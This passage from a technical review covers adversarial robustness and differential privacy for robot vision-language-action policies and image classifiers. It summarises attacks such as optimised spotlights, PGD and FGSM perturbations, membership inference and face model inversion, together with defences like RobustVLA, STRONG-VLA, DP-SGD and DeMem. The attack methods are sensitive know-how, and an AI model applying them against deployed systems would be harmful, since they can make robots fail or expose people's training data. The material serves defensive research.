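Robustness to altered inputs improved greatly, while success on undisturbed trials barely fell. The bandit accounts for 11 of the 17 points, and training on random input changes was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Disturbed actions remain a serious problem, with the full method still failing almost half the time. Success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8% under an external force on the arm, which training did not include.

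These tests measure resistance to faults more than resistance to an attacker. The disturbances are random or designed by hand, not computed against the finished model, so the results are weak evidence of how a policy would handle a mug with an adversarial texture. The choice of starting model mattered more than the defence. OpenVLA scored 27.9 points below π0 across the disturbances, and RobustVLA's training raised OpenVLA's score by 13.2 points.

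Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 for a real arm, a Fairino FR5, on four tasks such as putting bread on a plate. To test robustness, they added a neon light and stray objects, disturbed the motor calibration, interfered with the control signal, corrupted the camera image and gave spoken instructions in dialect. With 25 demonstrations per task, every model succeeded every time without disturbances, but with disturbances RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

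More demonstrations helped π0, the ordinary model, but it still did worse than RobustVLA. On the first task, picking up a bowl, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed trials after 25 demonstrations, 60% after 50 and 65% after 100, while RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5%, 92.5% and 95%. Each figure comes from 40 trials, which is enough to trust a 30-point gap.

A policy that learns in a simulator, like the kitchen robot's driving policy, can practise recovering from attacks. In *Sensor Adversarial Robustness Training for Robot Dogs under Perception Attacks*, Manuel, Norton and colleagues used FGSM on some training steps to alter a simulated robot dog's sensor readings, pushing the policy towards an unsafe command. The dog then acted on the altered readings, so training included the consequences of the attack. The retrained policy reached its target in 92 of 100 attacked runs.

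### Robustness first, precision afterwards

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that mixing clean and altered inputs in one training run gives the model conflicting objectives, because clean images train it to attend to fine detail and altered ones train it to ignore that detail. They measured this conflict in OpenVLA by comparing the gradients from clean data and from altered instructions. The cosine similarity was 0.09, where 1 means the gradients point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

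The method splits fine-tuning into two stages. In the first, the program alters the instructions, then the images, and makes the alterations more severe and more frequent as training proceeds. For an instruction, severity is the amount of inserted noise relative to the original length. For a partly covered image, it is the share of pixels hidden. In the second stage, the model trains only on clean data to regain its precision. Neither stage computes worst-case attacks, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense.

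The table compares both methods, with π0 as the starting model, on the five disturbances that Xie and colleagues used for the comparison.

| Disturbance | Ordinary π0 | RobustVLA | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 69.5% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 51.4% | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Image rotation | 73.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Image shift | 74.6% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Misleading instruction | 79.2% | 80.2% | 88.3% |

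Each method did best on the kinds of disturbance that its training emphasised. The RobustVLA figures match those of Guo and colleagues to the decimal, so Xie and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the model. Small differences in set-up could therefore explain some of the gaps.

An experiment with OpenVLA tests the argument for two-stage training more directly. On the altered instructions used in training, the model had a 65.6% success rate when trained on clean and altered data together and 68.1% when trained in two stages. On altered images, the rates were nearly the same, at 51.1% and 51.3%. On kinds of image change left out of training, the two-stage model scored 68.6%, the same as the model before any robust training. Without the second stage, the model scored only 64.8% on those changes, so the second stage does matter.

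The method's main benefit is therefore resistance to odd instructions, and the real robot trials support this. When the task was to put a carrot in a bowl, adding nonsense text to the instruction reduced the ordinary model's successes from ten out of ten trials to none, while the STRONG-VLA model still succeeded in all ten. In a second task, the STRONG-VLA model succeeded in only two of ten trials with the same nonsense text. Without any disturbance, it succeeded in six, compared with eight for the ordinary model.

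### Robustness that comes from ignoring information

A policy can become insensitive to a disturbance by learning to ignore the whole channel that carries it. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka showed in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (July 2026) that this happens with colour.

In one attack on robot policies, a search program varied a spotlight's colour, brightness, height and beam width in a simulator and kept the settings that pushed the arm furthest off course. The search needed no access to the model's internals. The optimised light cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action (VLA) model, on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% to zero. It moved the arm up to 115 cm from its normal path. Even randomly chosen spotlights cut success to between 8% and 22%.

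The usual remedy is to vary the colours, brightness and sharpness of the training images at random. This gave 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% success under the optimised light, but the model had stopped using colour. When Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera images to greyscale, it scored 90.5% on the Object tasks, slightly more than in colour, while the ordinary model fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. The benchmark did not reveal that the model ignored colour, because its tasks rarely require telling apart objects that differ only in colour.

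They tested the models on a real arm with a task that does require it, picking up either a red or a blue ball as instructed. The table gives SmolVLA's results over 80 trials per condition.

| Changes to training images | Success, normal light | Success, spotlight | Failures due to wrong colour, normal light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 21.3% | 12% |
| All colour properties, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% | 90% |
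| Brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness, with hue fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% | 0% |

With hue varied, the model picked the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, no better than chance. Keeping hue fixed solved this without making the model less robust to the spotlight. It helped π0.5 much less, which reached only 51.3% in normal light. That model often chose the wrong colour even without robust training, so Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the cause.

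One remedy is described as adversarial training, but its program draws the image changes at random because searching for the worst one would take too much computation. True adversarial training carries the same risk of teaching a model to ignore colour. RobustVLA's input term rewards the model for giving the same action however the image is changed, so it would have this effect if an engineer included hue among the allowed changes.

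Control policies can also ignore their language instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, an empty instruction, and its success on the Object tasks hardly changed. When they kept the scene and named a different object, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm often carried out the original task. Such a model could appear robust to reworded instructions without understanding any of them. Developers should therefore pair every test in which the right action stays the same with one in which a small change makes a different action right, such as asking for the blue mug instead of the red one.

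### Private fine-tuning on a few hundred demonstrations

Peng and colleagues showed that VLA models leak their fine-tuning demonstrations almost perfectly, and DP-SGD is the obvious remedy. For example, a developer might fine-tune a VLA model on 216 demonstrations, about as many as Peng and colleagues used for each group of tasks. The privacy unit would be the demonstration, so DP-SGD would clip one gradient per demonstration. The developer would keep the pretrained model frozen and train only adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adjust its behaviour.

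With one million adapter weights, batches of 32 demonstrations and σ = 1, the noise-to-signal formula gives

σ√*d* / *B* = 1 × 1,000 / 32 ≈ 31

so the noise in each update is about 31 times as large as the largest possible signal. Training can survive a ratio above 1 if it takes many small steps, but this dataset does not allow many. Each demonstration enters 15% of the batches, and by a common approximation the budget reaches ε = 8, at δ = 0.00001, after about 70 steps. That estimate is optimistic at such a high sampling rate. Peng and colleagues trained OpenVLA for at least 25,000 steps.

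The table shows what would reduce the ratio, for 70 steps at the same budget.

| Change | σ needed | Noise relative to largest signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 31 |
| All 216 demonstrations in every batch | 5 | 23 |
| 10,000 adapter weights instead of a million | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, all in every batch | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 weights | 5 | 0.05 |

As with perception networks, training fewer weights helps far more than using larger batches. Collecting more demonstrations helps most, and the kitchen robot's 10,000 demonstrations would be enough to make private fine-tuning plausible. Including all of them in every batch takes less computation than it might seem, since the program can sample a few frames from each demonstration and still clip gradients once per demonstration.

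### Private learning by trial and error

*Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025) presents a differentially private method for training policies from rewards. Each user contributes one trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task, and the trajectory is the privacy unit.

1. Eight users each run the current policy once.
2. For each user, the program computes an improved version of the policy from that user's trajectory alone, using PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they did better than expected. It may go over the same trajectory several times.
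3. The program clips the resulting change in the weights to the clipping norm *C*, so that several passes over one trajectory still count as one contribution.
4. It averages the eight changes, adds noise with a standard deviation of σ*C*/8 to each weight, and applies the result.
5. It deletes the eight trajectories.

The last step limits the privacy loss because each trajectory affects only one update. The ε for the whole training run therefore equals the ε for one update, however long training lasts. But every update needs trajectories from new people, so a run of 1,000 updates uses 8,000 trajectories.

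PPO limits how far one update can change the policy, because a large change can ruin it. Rio and colleagues found that gradient clipping made this limit unnecessary. They also proved that the clipping threshold *C* must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/(σ√*d*), where σ is the noise multiplier and *d* is the number of weights, to keep the noisy update within a chosen distance of the old policy.

The table gives the average return (total reward; higher is better) in simulated tasks for policies with two small hidden layers. The ε values come from Rio and colleagues' formula at δ = 0.00001.

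| Task | PPO without privacy | Private, less noise | Private, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole | 493 | 496 (ε ≈ 5) | 376 (ε ≈ 1.6) |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part arm | −82 | −83 (ε ≈ 5) | −90 (ε ≈ 1.6) |
| HalfCheetah: run on two legs | 2,106 | 1,549 (ε ≈ 290) | 1,328 (ε ≈ 95) |
| Hopper: hop on one leg | 2,208 | 645 (ε ≈ 290) | 809 (ε ≈ 95) |

On the two simplest tasks, privacy at ε ≈ 5 caused no measurable loss in performance. The method fails to give useful privacy on the two walking robots, which are much closer to real robot control. HalfCheetah kept 74% of its return at ε ≈ 290, a budget that gives no meaningful guarantee, and Hopper lost most of its return at the same budget. Rio and colleagues call these privacy levels "weaker" but do not give an ε for either walking task. They report ε ≈ 38 for a simulated insulin-dosing task with σ = 0.1. This matches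 a simple formula at δ = 0.001, but they restrict that formula to ε below 1, and the one they recommend instead gives about 83.

For the kitchen robot, this method would make sense only after release, if thousands of customers' robots each contributed one attempt at a chore. It would also require trying out half-trained policies in people's kitchens.

### Private synthetic trajectories

A developer can also use the privacy budget once to train a generator of synthetic data, then train any number of policies on its output. *PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a generator for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded actions and rewards without interacting with its environment.

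The generator is a diffusion model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic data by removing noise in steps. Gong and colleagues first trained it on public data from related tasks, such as other mazes with the same robot, then fine-tuned it on the private data with DP-SGD. During public training, they replaced 30% of each batch with the generator's most unusual output, because policies learn better from varied data. Without that replacement, returns on one maze fell by about 16%, and without public pretraining they fell by about 26%.

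Whole trajectories are too long to generate at once, so the program cuts them into fragments, and the generator produces each fragment from the last step of the previous one. For trajectory-level privacy, the program clips each fragment's gradient to norm at most *C* and averages the clipped gradients within a trajectory. The average also has norm at most *C*, so the trajectory still counts as one record.

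The table shows the average score over three learning algorithms, on a scale where 0 is poor and 100 is expert performance. The maze score is also an average over three mazes. A transition is a single time step.

| Task | Real data, no privacy | One transition private, ε = 1 | One transition private, ε = 10 | Whole trajectory private, ε = 1 | Whole trajectory private, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
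| Steering a ball through mazes | 78.6 | 51.9 | 69.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| Simulated kitchen tasks | 22.7 | 6.7 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 52.5 | 30.4 | 43.6 | not tested | not tested |

Protecting single transitions preserved most of the performance at ε = 10, but it has the same flaw as protecting single camera frames. Protecting whole trajectories at the same ε left policies with about half their score on the mazes and a third on the kitchen tasks. Gong and colleagues did not test trajectory-level protection on HalfCheetah because the dataset has too few trajectories. With transition-level protection, one algorithm's policies scored 70.3 on the smallest maze when the generator was privately fine-tuned, and 6.6 when it was trained only on public data.

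PrivORL's datasets all consist of short lists of numbers such as positions and speeds. Each transition has 11 numbers in the mazes and 130 in the kitchen, compared with about 150,000 for a single camera image. A private generator of realistic kitchen video would be far harder to train than a private policy, so PrivORL's results support using private synthetic data for joint positions and motor commands, but not yet for a VLA model's images.

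### Methods that protect something other than the training data

Some robot research uses "privacy" for methods that do not limit what a trained policy reveals about its training records. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) studies a robot that several people fine-tune to their own preferences, such as how they like dinner prepared. Each person has a key, such as a password, which small networks turn into a list of numbers that the policy multiplies its internal signals by. The robot follows a person's preferences when given that person's key, and behaves like the original policy if the key is wrong or missing.

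PRoP stops a housemate or guest from running the robot to discover someone's habits. Christie and colleagues contrast it with differentially private training, which protects the training data rather than the policy's output. PRoP adds no noise and sets no limit on what the weights reveal about one demonstration. It also doesn't prevent someone with a copy of the model from trying many passwords. Encrypting the whole computation would give stronger protection, but in Christie and colleagues' tests it ran up to ten million times slower.

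PRoP adapts a model to one person's tastes, which differential privacy cannot do. A guarantee that covers everything a person contributed prevents the shared model from learning that person's tastes. The kitchen robot's maker could train the shared model with differential privacy and store each family's adjustments separately, on that family's robot.

*Adaptive Privacy-Preserving Hierarchical Coordination for Multi-Robot Systems* (Fatima, 2026), a poster at an ICML 2026 symposium, applies differential privacy to live data. Five simulated robots divide ten tasks on a grid, and each chooses its action from information about the others' positions and the unfinished tasks. The program adds noise to that information while the robots work. The robots finished all the tasks in 99.8% of runs without noise and in about 69% with noise at σ = 1.

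Fatima reports ε ≈ 4.85 for a single time step at that noise level and leaves the total over a run for later work. If an observer sees the noisy information at every step, the exact formula for repeated Gaussian noise gives ε ≈ 160 for a run of 200 steps, the maximum length. Even a small total would protect only the robots' positions during operation. Protecting the people whose recordings trained the policy would still require private training.

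## How each defence changes the other's results

Adversarial training and private training each reduce accuracy, and each also affects the protection the other provides. Adversarial training usually makes it easier to tell which records a network learned from. Private training can make a network easier or harder to fool, and researchers disagree about which is more common. Most of the evidence comes from networks that classify handwritten digits, small photos or faces.

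### Adversarial training makes members easier to spot

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference against networks trained with six common defences against adversarial examples. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a review of how privacy, robustness and similar goals interfere with each other, reports that all six defences made the attack more successful than it was against the same network without a defence.

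Overfitting explains much of why adversarial training makes it easier to tell which images a model was trained on. The overfitted CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* correctly classified 84% of its training images under attack, but only 43% of new ones. An attacker with a copy of the network could craft an adversarial example from each image and guess that the image was in the training set whenever the network still classified it correctly. If half the images came from the training set, the guess would be right 70.5% of the time. After ordinary training, accuracy on training images and new images differs by less than ten points, so a guess based on whether the network classifies the unaltered image correctly would be right at most 55% of the time.

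Adversarial training also gives single records more weight, because it trains the network to give the right answer everywhere within γ of each recorded image, not only at the image itself as in ordinary training. One unusual photo therefore shapes the network's answers over a neighbourhood of inputs, and an attacker can look for that neighbourhood.

However, *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) cites a proof that an adversarially trained model can leak either more or less than an ordinary one, depending on the radius and the amount of training data.

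Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, tried to reduce the leakage without losing robustness. For each training method, they trained 128 networks, each on about half of the images, and used a strong membership attack called LiRA. For each candidate image, LiRA compares the network's behaviour with that of networks trained with and without the image. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photos as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes.

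| Images | Training | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 20.3% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with DeMem | 12.4% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with DeMem | 8.5% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 67.2% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD with DeMem | 64.7% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 52.6% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with DeMem | 47.8% | 16.8% |

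DeMem cut leakage by more than a third for PGD training on CIFAR-10 and lowered robust accuracy by one point. It hardly helped on CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many images. The choice of training method mattered as much as DeMem. On CIFAR-10, TRADES alone leaked slightly less than PGD training with DeMem and had nine points higher robust accuracy.

DeMem adds the variance of the losses in a batch, multiplied by a factor λ, to the training loss. This multiplies a record's weight in the update by 1 + 2λ(loss − average loss). With λ = 0.25 and an average loss of 1, a hard record with a loss of 3 counts double, while an easy one with a loss of 0.2 counts 0.6 times. The records that a network is most likely to memorise are usually the hard ones, so a high loss is an easily computed sign of risk. DeMem therefore makes the network train harder on the risky records, although Luo and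 Li describe the added term as a penalty on them. The method probably works because it stops the losses of well-fitted members from falling far below those of non-members.

Even in the best CIFAR-10 result, an attacker can identify 8.5% of the training examples with almost no false positives, and DeMem does not guarantee protection against a better attack.

### Reconstructing faces

Model inversion attacks reconstruct what a class in the training data looks like. The usual target is a face-recognition network with one output per person. An attacker with a copy of the network uses a separate image generator, trained on other people's faces, to search for a face that the network confidently classifies as the victim. Researchers score the attack by checking whether an independent classifier also identifies the reconstructed face as the victim.

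Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that three defences against this attack also make networks easier to fool. MID and BiDO limit how much a network's internal signals depend on the input image. TL-DMI starts from a pretrained network and fine-tunes only part of it on the private photos. The table gives results for one network design on FaceScrub, a set of photos of several hundred people. The radius is about an eighth of one pixel step, because at γ = 8 none of the networks resisted any attacks.

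| Defence | Reconstructions identified as the right person | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, γ ≈ 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |

Across 18 networks of this kind, clean accuracy and accuracy at three tiny radii together explained about 95% of the variation in leakage. Torp and colleagues argue that a network relying on visible features, such as the shape of a nose, is both harder to fool and easier to invert. A network can also rely on faint pixel patterns that happen to differ between people. An attacker can change these patterns without anyone noticing, but they don't help reconstruct a face.

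They tested this idea by training networks to use the faint patterns. They altered a photo of one person until the network identified it as someone else, then trained the network on the altered photo labelled with the second person's name. They assigned ten networks at random to this treatment or to ordinary training, and the treatment cut successful reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the correlation, but it shows only that removing robustness protects the faces, not that adding robustness exposes them.

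Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, addressed that question by attacking adversarially trained networks directly. The answer depended on which classifier identified the reconstructed faces. The table compares an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one on the same FaceScrub reconstructions.

| Training of the attacked network | Identified by the ordinary judge | Identified by the adversarially trained judge |
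|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, smaller radius | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial, larger radius | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluation network's results as the truth. They also used FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, to measure the distance between each reconstruction and the person's real photos. Under the strongest of their attacks, the reconstructions from the ordinary network were closest, at 0.71, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for the two adversarially trained ones. This supports the ordinary evaluation network's results, but FaceNet may also rely on faint patterns. Asking people whether they recognise the faces would be a better test.

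Smith and colleagues' other finding is firmer. When they changed the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold, reconstructions from a network defended with a training method called NegLS rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. With the stronger attacks and the adversarially trained judge, a formula fitted only to undefended networks and the three defences above also predicted leakage fairly well for other defences.

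Model inversion and membership inference measure different kinds of leakage. Torp and colleagues trained a network on photos with randomly shuffled names, so that it had to memorise every photo. It gave the assigned name for 99.6% of its training photos and was right on 0.1% of new ones. Anyone with a photo and its assigned name could tell almost perfectly whether it was in the training set, but the faces reconstructed by model inversion were useless. When networks were trained on photos with more than 97% of the pixels deleted, model inversion still produced recognisable faces 59% of the time. Model inversion recovers what a person looks like across many photos, so a DP guarantee for single photos would not necessarily stop it.

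Model inversion would be a threat for the kitchen robot if it recognised family members using a network with one output per person. Its perception network instead has a single "person" class, and a reconstruction of that class would not resemble any particular person.

### Private networks that are easier to fool

Tursynbek and colleagues tested the reverse, whether private training weakens a network against attacks. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with and without DP-SGD. The private version used σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gives ε below 5 at δ = 0.000001. Private training lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 96.5%, a drop of 2.6 points. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a radius of about 26 pixel steps, it lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 60.9%, a drop of 19.5 points.

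They also estimated how far an attacker must move an average digit to change the network's answer. The distance was about 15% shorter for the private network. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from layers pretrained on CIFAR-100, it was about 11% shorter.

Changes that involve no attacker hurt the private network even more. The table gives accuracy on altered digits from Tursynbek and colleagues' tests.

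| Change to the digits | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Speckle noise | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Motion blur | 95.9% | 85.9% |
| Digit moved off centre | 56.3% | 31.0% |
| Frost | 94.1% | 30.6% |
| Brighter image | 96.7% | 27.6% |
| Fog | 91.6% | 27.0% |

The pattern suggests a cause that Tursynbek and colleagues do not discuss. The background of an MNIST image is always black, so the weights that respond to the edges of the picture get almost no training signal, but DP-SGD still adds noise to them. While the background stays black, these noisy weights are multiplied by zero and have no effect. Fog, frost and extra brightness light up the background, and moving the digit puts it where the training images had only black pixels. Speckle noise, which leaves a black background black, barely hurt the private network.

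Theory points the same way about the effect of noise. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived a limit on the loss under attack for a small convolutional network trained with DP-SGD. Leaving out constants, the noise adds a term

γ · *d* · √(*Td*) · *s* / *m*

to that limit, where *T* is the number of training steps, *d* the number of values in an image patch, *s* the standard deviation of the noise in each update and *m* the number of neurons per class. The noise pushes every weight in random directions, and the total displacement grows with the square root of the number of steps. An attacker's change to the input is multiplied by the weights, so larger weights turn the same change into a larger error.

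The formula gives an upper limit on the damage from the noise, so the actual damage may be smaller. In a simulation that matched the theory's assumptions, Xu and Chen found that the loss under attack rose with the noise for some groups of data. In their test on real images from CIFAR-10, accuracy was 3% at ε = 3 and γ = 4, but they did not include a network trained without privacy for comparison. An ordinary network of that size would probably also do badly.

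### Robustness that vanishes when the attack changes

Tursynbek and colleagues found that some private networks seemed more robust than ordinary ones. Raising the clipping norm far enough increased accuracy under strong FGSM attacks. They suggested that the gradient noise might help training find better weights.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attribute most of this gain to gradient masking. They trained two small networks on MNIST at several noise multipliers and clipping norms, then attacked them with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the boundary attack. The first two follow gradients, with Carlini–Wagner searching for the smallest change that fools the network. The boundary attack uses only the network's predicted labels. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves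 it step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

The table gives results for one of the two designs. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Change that Carlini–Wagner needs to fool the network every time | Success of the boundary attack with a change of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1% |
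| Private, σ = 1.3, *C* = 1 | 1.37 | 21.6% |
| Private, σ = 2, *C* = 10 | 0.29 | 98.3% |
| Private, σ = 2, *C* = 5 | 1.34 | 95.3% |

The network in the last row resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack better than the ordinary network did, but the boundary attack fooled it on 95.3% of images. Most of its gradients were exactly zero and the rest were extremely large, so they gave little useful information to attacks that follow gradients. PGD also stopped making progress after a few steps, even when Boenisch and colleagues allowed many more. Cresswell's review describes the rise from 19% to 95% as a rise in membership inference, but both figures count adversarial examples.

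Noise on this scale can make the weights large and random. With the learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 250 that Boenisch and colleagues used, noise at σ = 2 and *C* = 10 moves each weight by about 0.004 per step. Over the 12,000 steps of training, these random moves add up to about 0.44 if nothing pulls the weights back, which is large for a weight in a small network. With *C* = 1, the total is about 0.04. Large random weights can leave many neurons switched off for every input, and those neurons pass on no gradient.

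At *C* = 1, the evidence against private training is much weaker. The private network in the second row of the table was slightly more vulnerable than the ordinary one to the boundary attack, but the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a larger change to fool it. When Boenisch and colleagues clipped the gradients to *C* = 1 and added no noise, the required change was even larger, at 1.41. On their other network design, private training made the Carlini–Wagner attack easier at every setting. The damage therefore comes mainly from the noise, and clipping alone may sometimes help.

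### Clipping and the learning rate

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that private training does not make networks easier to fool and that earlier studies used poor settings. They start with a linear classifier for two classes, one of which varies more than the other.

An example with a single input value illustrates the argument. Class A has values around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and class B has values around +1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The classifier answers "B" for any value above a threshold. The best threshold for unaltered inputs is −0.50, closer to class A, because class B's values are more spread out. If an attacker can move any value by 0.2, which is a full standard deviation for class A, the best threshold shifts away from A to −0.36.

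| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 98.2% | 94.1% |
| −0.36 | 97.7% | 95.6% |

During training, each record from class B pushes the threshold down and each record from class A pushes it up. Records that the classifier misclassifies or nearly misclassifies push harder. At the robust threshold of −0.36, class B has more of these records, so ordinary training pushes the threshold down towards −0.50. DP-SGD with a very small clipping norm cuts every push to the same size, so if the classes have equally many records, the pushes cancel and the threshold can stay at −0.36. Bu and Zhang prove that any private threshold on the robust side of −0.50 is the best linear classifier for some radius. Under mild conditions, any threshold with higher clean accuracy is then less robust.

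The argument is correct, but it shows only that clipping allows training to stop at a robust threshold, not that clipping moves the threshold there. If every push has the same size, the pushes cancel at every threshold, including bad ones, so the final threshold depends on where training starts, how long it runs and how large its steps are. In the example, every threshold between −0.50 and 0 is the best one for some radius between 0 and 0.66, so training that starts at 0 and stops early also gives a robust classifier, with or without privacy. The analysis also leaves out the noise, which has little effect on a single threshold but a large effect on a model with millions of weights.

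The experiments support the more modest claim that the results depend heavily on the settings. Bu and Zhang took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, with ε = 2 for the private versions. They then attacked the trained models with 20 steps of PGD at γ = 2. The table shows some of the learning rates they tried.

| Training | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
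|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1/256 | 84.36% | 75.45% |
| Private | 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% |
| Private | 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% |
| Private | 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% |
| Private | 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% |
| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| Ordinary | 1/4 | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.60% | 55.87% |

All the private networks have the same privacy guarantee, because the learning rate doesn't affect the privacy budget. The one with the highest clean accuracy beats the network trained at a learning rate of 1/64 by about three points on that measure, but its robust accuracy is 54 points lower. Ordinary training shows the same pattern more weakly. A likely reason is that small steps leave the last layer relying on the strongest features, while larger steps also fit weak features that add a little accuracy but that an attacker can easily reverse.

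The best private network was only about 1.5 points more robust than the best ordinary one, and it was five points less accurate on unaltered images. Privacy therefore does not always harm robustness, but these results give little reason to use it as a defence against attacks.

### Why the studies disagree

The table combines results from different experiments. The first row comes from Tursynbek and colleagues, and the others come from Bu and Zhang at ε = 2. All the experiments use PGD.

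| Images | Layers trained | Settings chosen for | γ | Private | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | all, from scratch | one fixed setting | 26 | 60.9% | 80.4% |
| Digits | all, from scratch | clean accuracy | 16 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | all, from scratch | clean accuracy | 8 | 54.6% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | last layer, pretrained network | clean accuracy | 4 | 0.2% | 16.0% |
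| CIFAR-10 | last layer, pretrained network | robust accuracy | 4 | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| Faces (is the person smiling?) | all, pretrained network | no careful search | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Most of the dispute comes from how researchers chose the learning rate and clipping norm. The two CIFAR-10 rows use the same images, pretrained network, privacy budget and attack, yet private training does either far worse or clearly better than ordinary training, depending on those two settings. Tursynbek et al. and Boenisch et al. kept the learning rate fixed, so a better setting may exist. Bu and Zhang's results do not show that an engineer who tunes for clean accuracy, as most do, will get a model that resists attack.

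The results also depend on the dataset. On digits, the private network was less robust even in Bu and Zhang's own tests at ε = 2, but on pictures of clothing it was more robust. The radii are not comparable across datasets either, because a network can still read a black-and-white digit after a change of 26 steps, while the same change would make it misclassify many photos.

Gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the good CIFAR-10 result. Only the last layer was trained privately, and a single linear layer has no neurons to switch off. Accuracy also fell from 68.9% at γ = 4 to 39.6% at γ = 8 and 1.2% at γ = 16, as it should when gradients are useful. A stronger version of PGD gave the same 68.9%. However, Bu and Zhang do not report a gradient-free attack, which would be a more convincing check.

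Pretraining separates the strong results from the weak ones, but it does not guarantee robustness. Bu and Zhang's face networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, yet after private training of all their layers, an attack of two pixel steps defeated them almost completely. The ordinarily trained versions also failed. Freezing part of the network isn't a reliable remedy either, since TL-DMI does this and its face network had no robustness at an eighth of a pixel step. The robustness of the CIFAR-10 networks may therefore depend on that particular pretrained network and on images with large, simple objects.

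Private training also gave less robustness than adversarial training. When Bu and Zhang trained the last layer on adversarial examples without privacy, the network reached 93.4% clean accuracy and 83.1% robust accuracy at γ = 4. The best network they trained privately on unaltered images, at ε = 8, reached 91.2% and 71.1%.

### What applies to robot images

None of these experiments used images from a robot, but some of their findings depend less on the type of image than others.

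Adversarial training probably increases membership leakage in robot models too, and the effect may well be worse than in image classifiers. The leakage grows with overfitting, and robot datasets are small and full of near copies. Models trained on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, leaked far more than those trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training may add little leakage to VLA models, though, because Peng and colleagues could already identify whole training demonstrations almost perfectly after ordinary fine-tuning. It could add much more to a perception network trained on more varied footage, so it makes sense for the maker to rerun membership inference after adding it.

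The learning rate should also matter for robot models, since it mattered in both private and ordinary training. A robot maker who trains only the last stage of a detector privately, an approach the noise formula supports, has a set-up close to Bu and Zhang's on CIFAR-10. The maker should choose the learning rate by both robust and clean accuracy, using public kitchen images. The value of 1/64 applies only to Bu and Zhang's experiment.

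The exact robust accuracies almost certainly won't carry over to robots. CIFAR-10 photos are 32 pixels wide and show one object each, whereas a robot's camera image is much larger and the object that matters may be small. Xu and Chen imitated this by surrounding each digit with an empty border and shrinking the picture back to its original size. When the border made up 75% of the image, the private network's clean accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and its accuracy under attack from 95% to 1%. Smaller digits would also lower an ordinary network's accuracy, but Xu and Chen don't report by how much.

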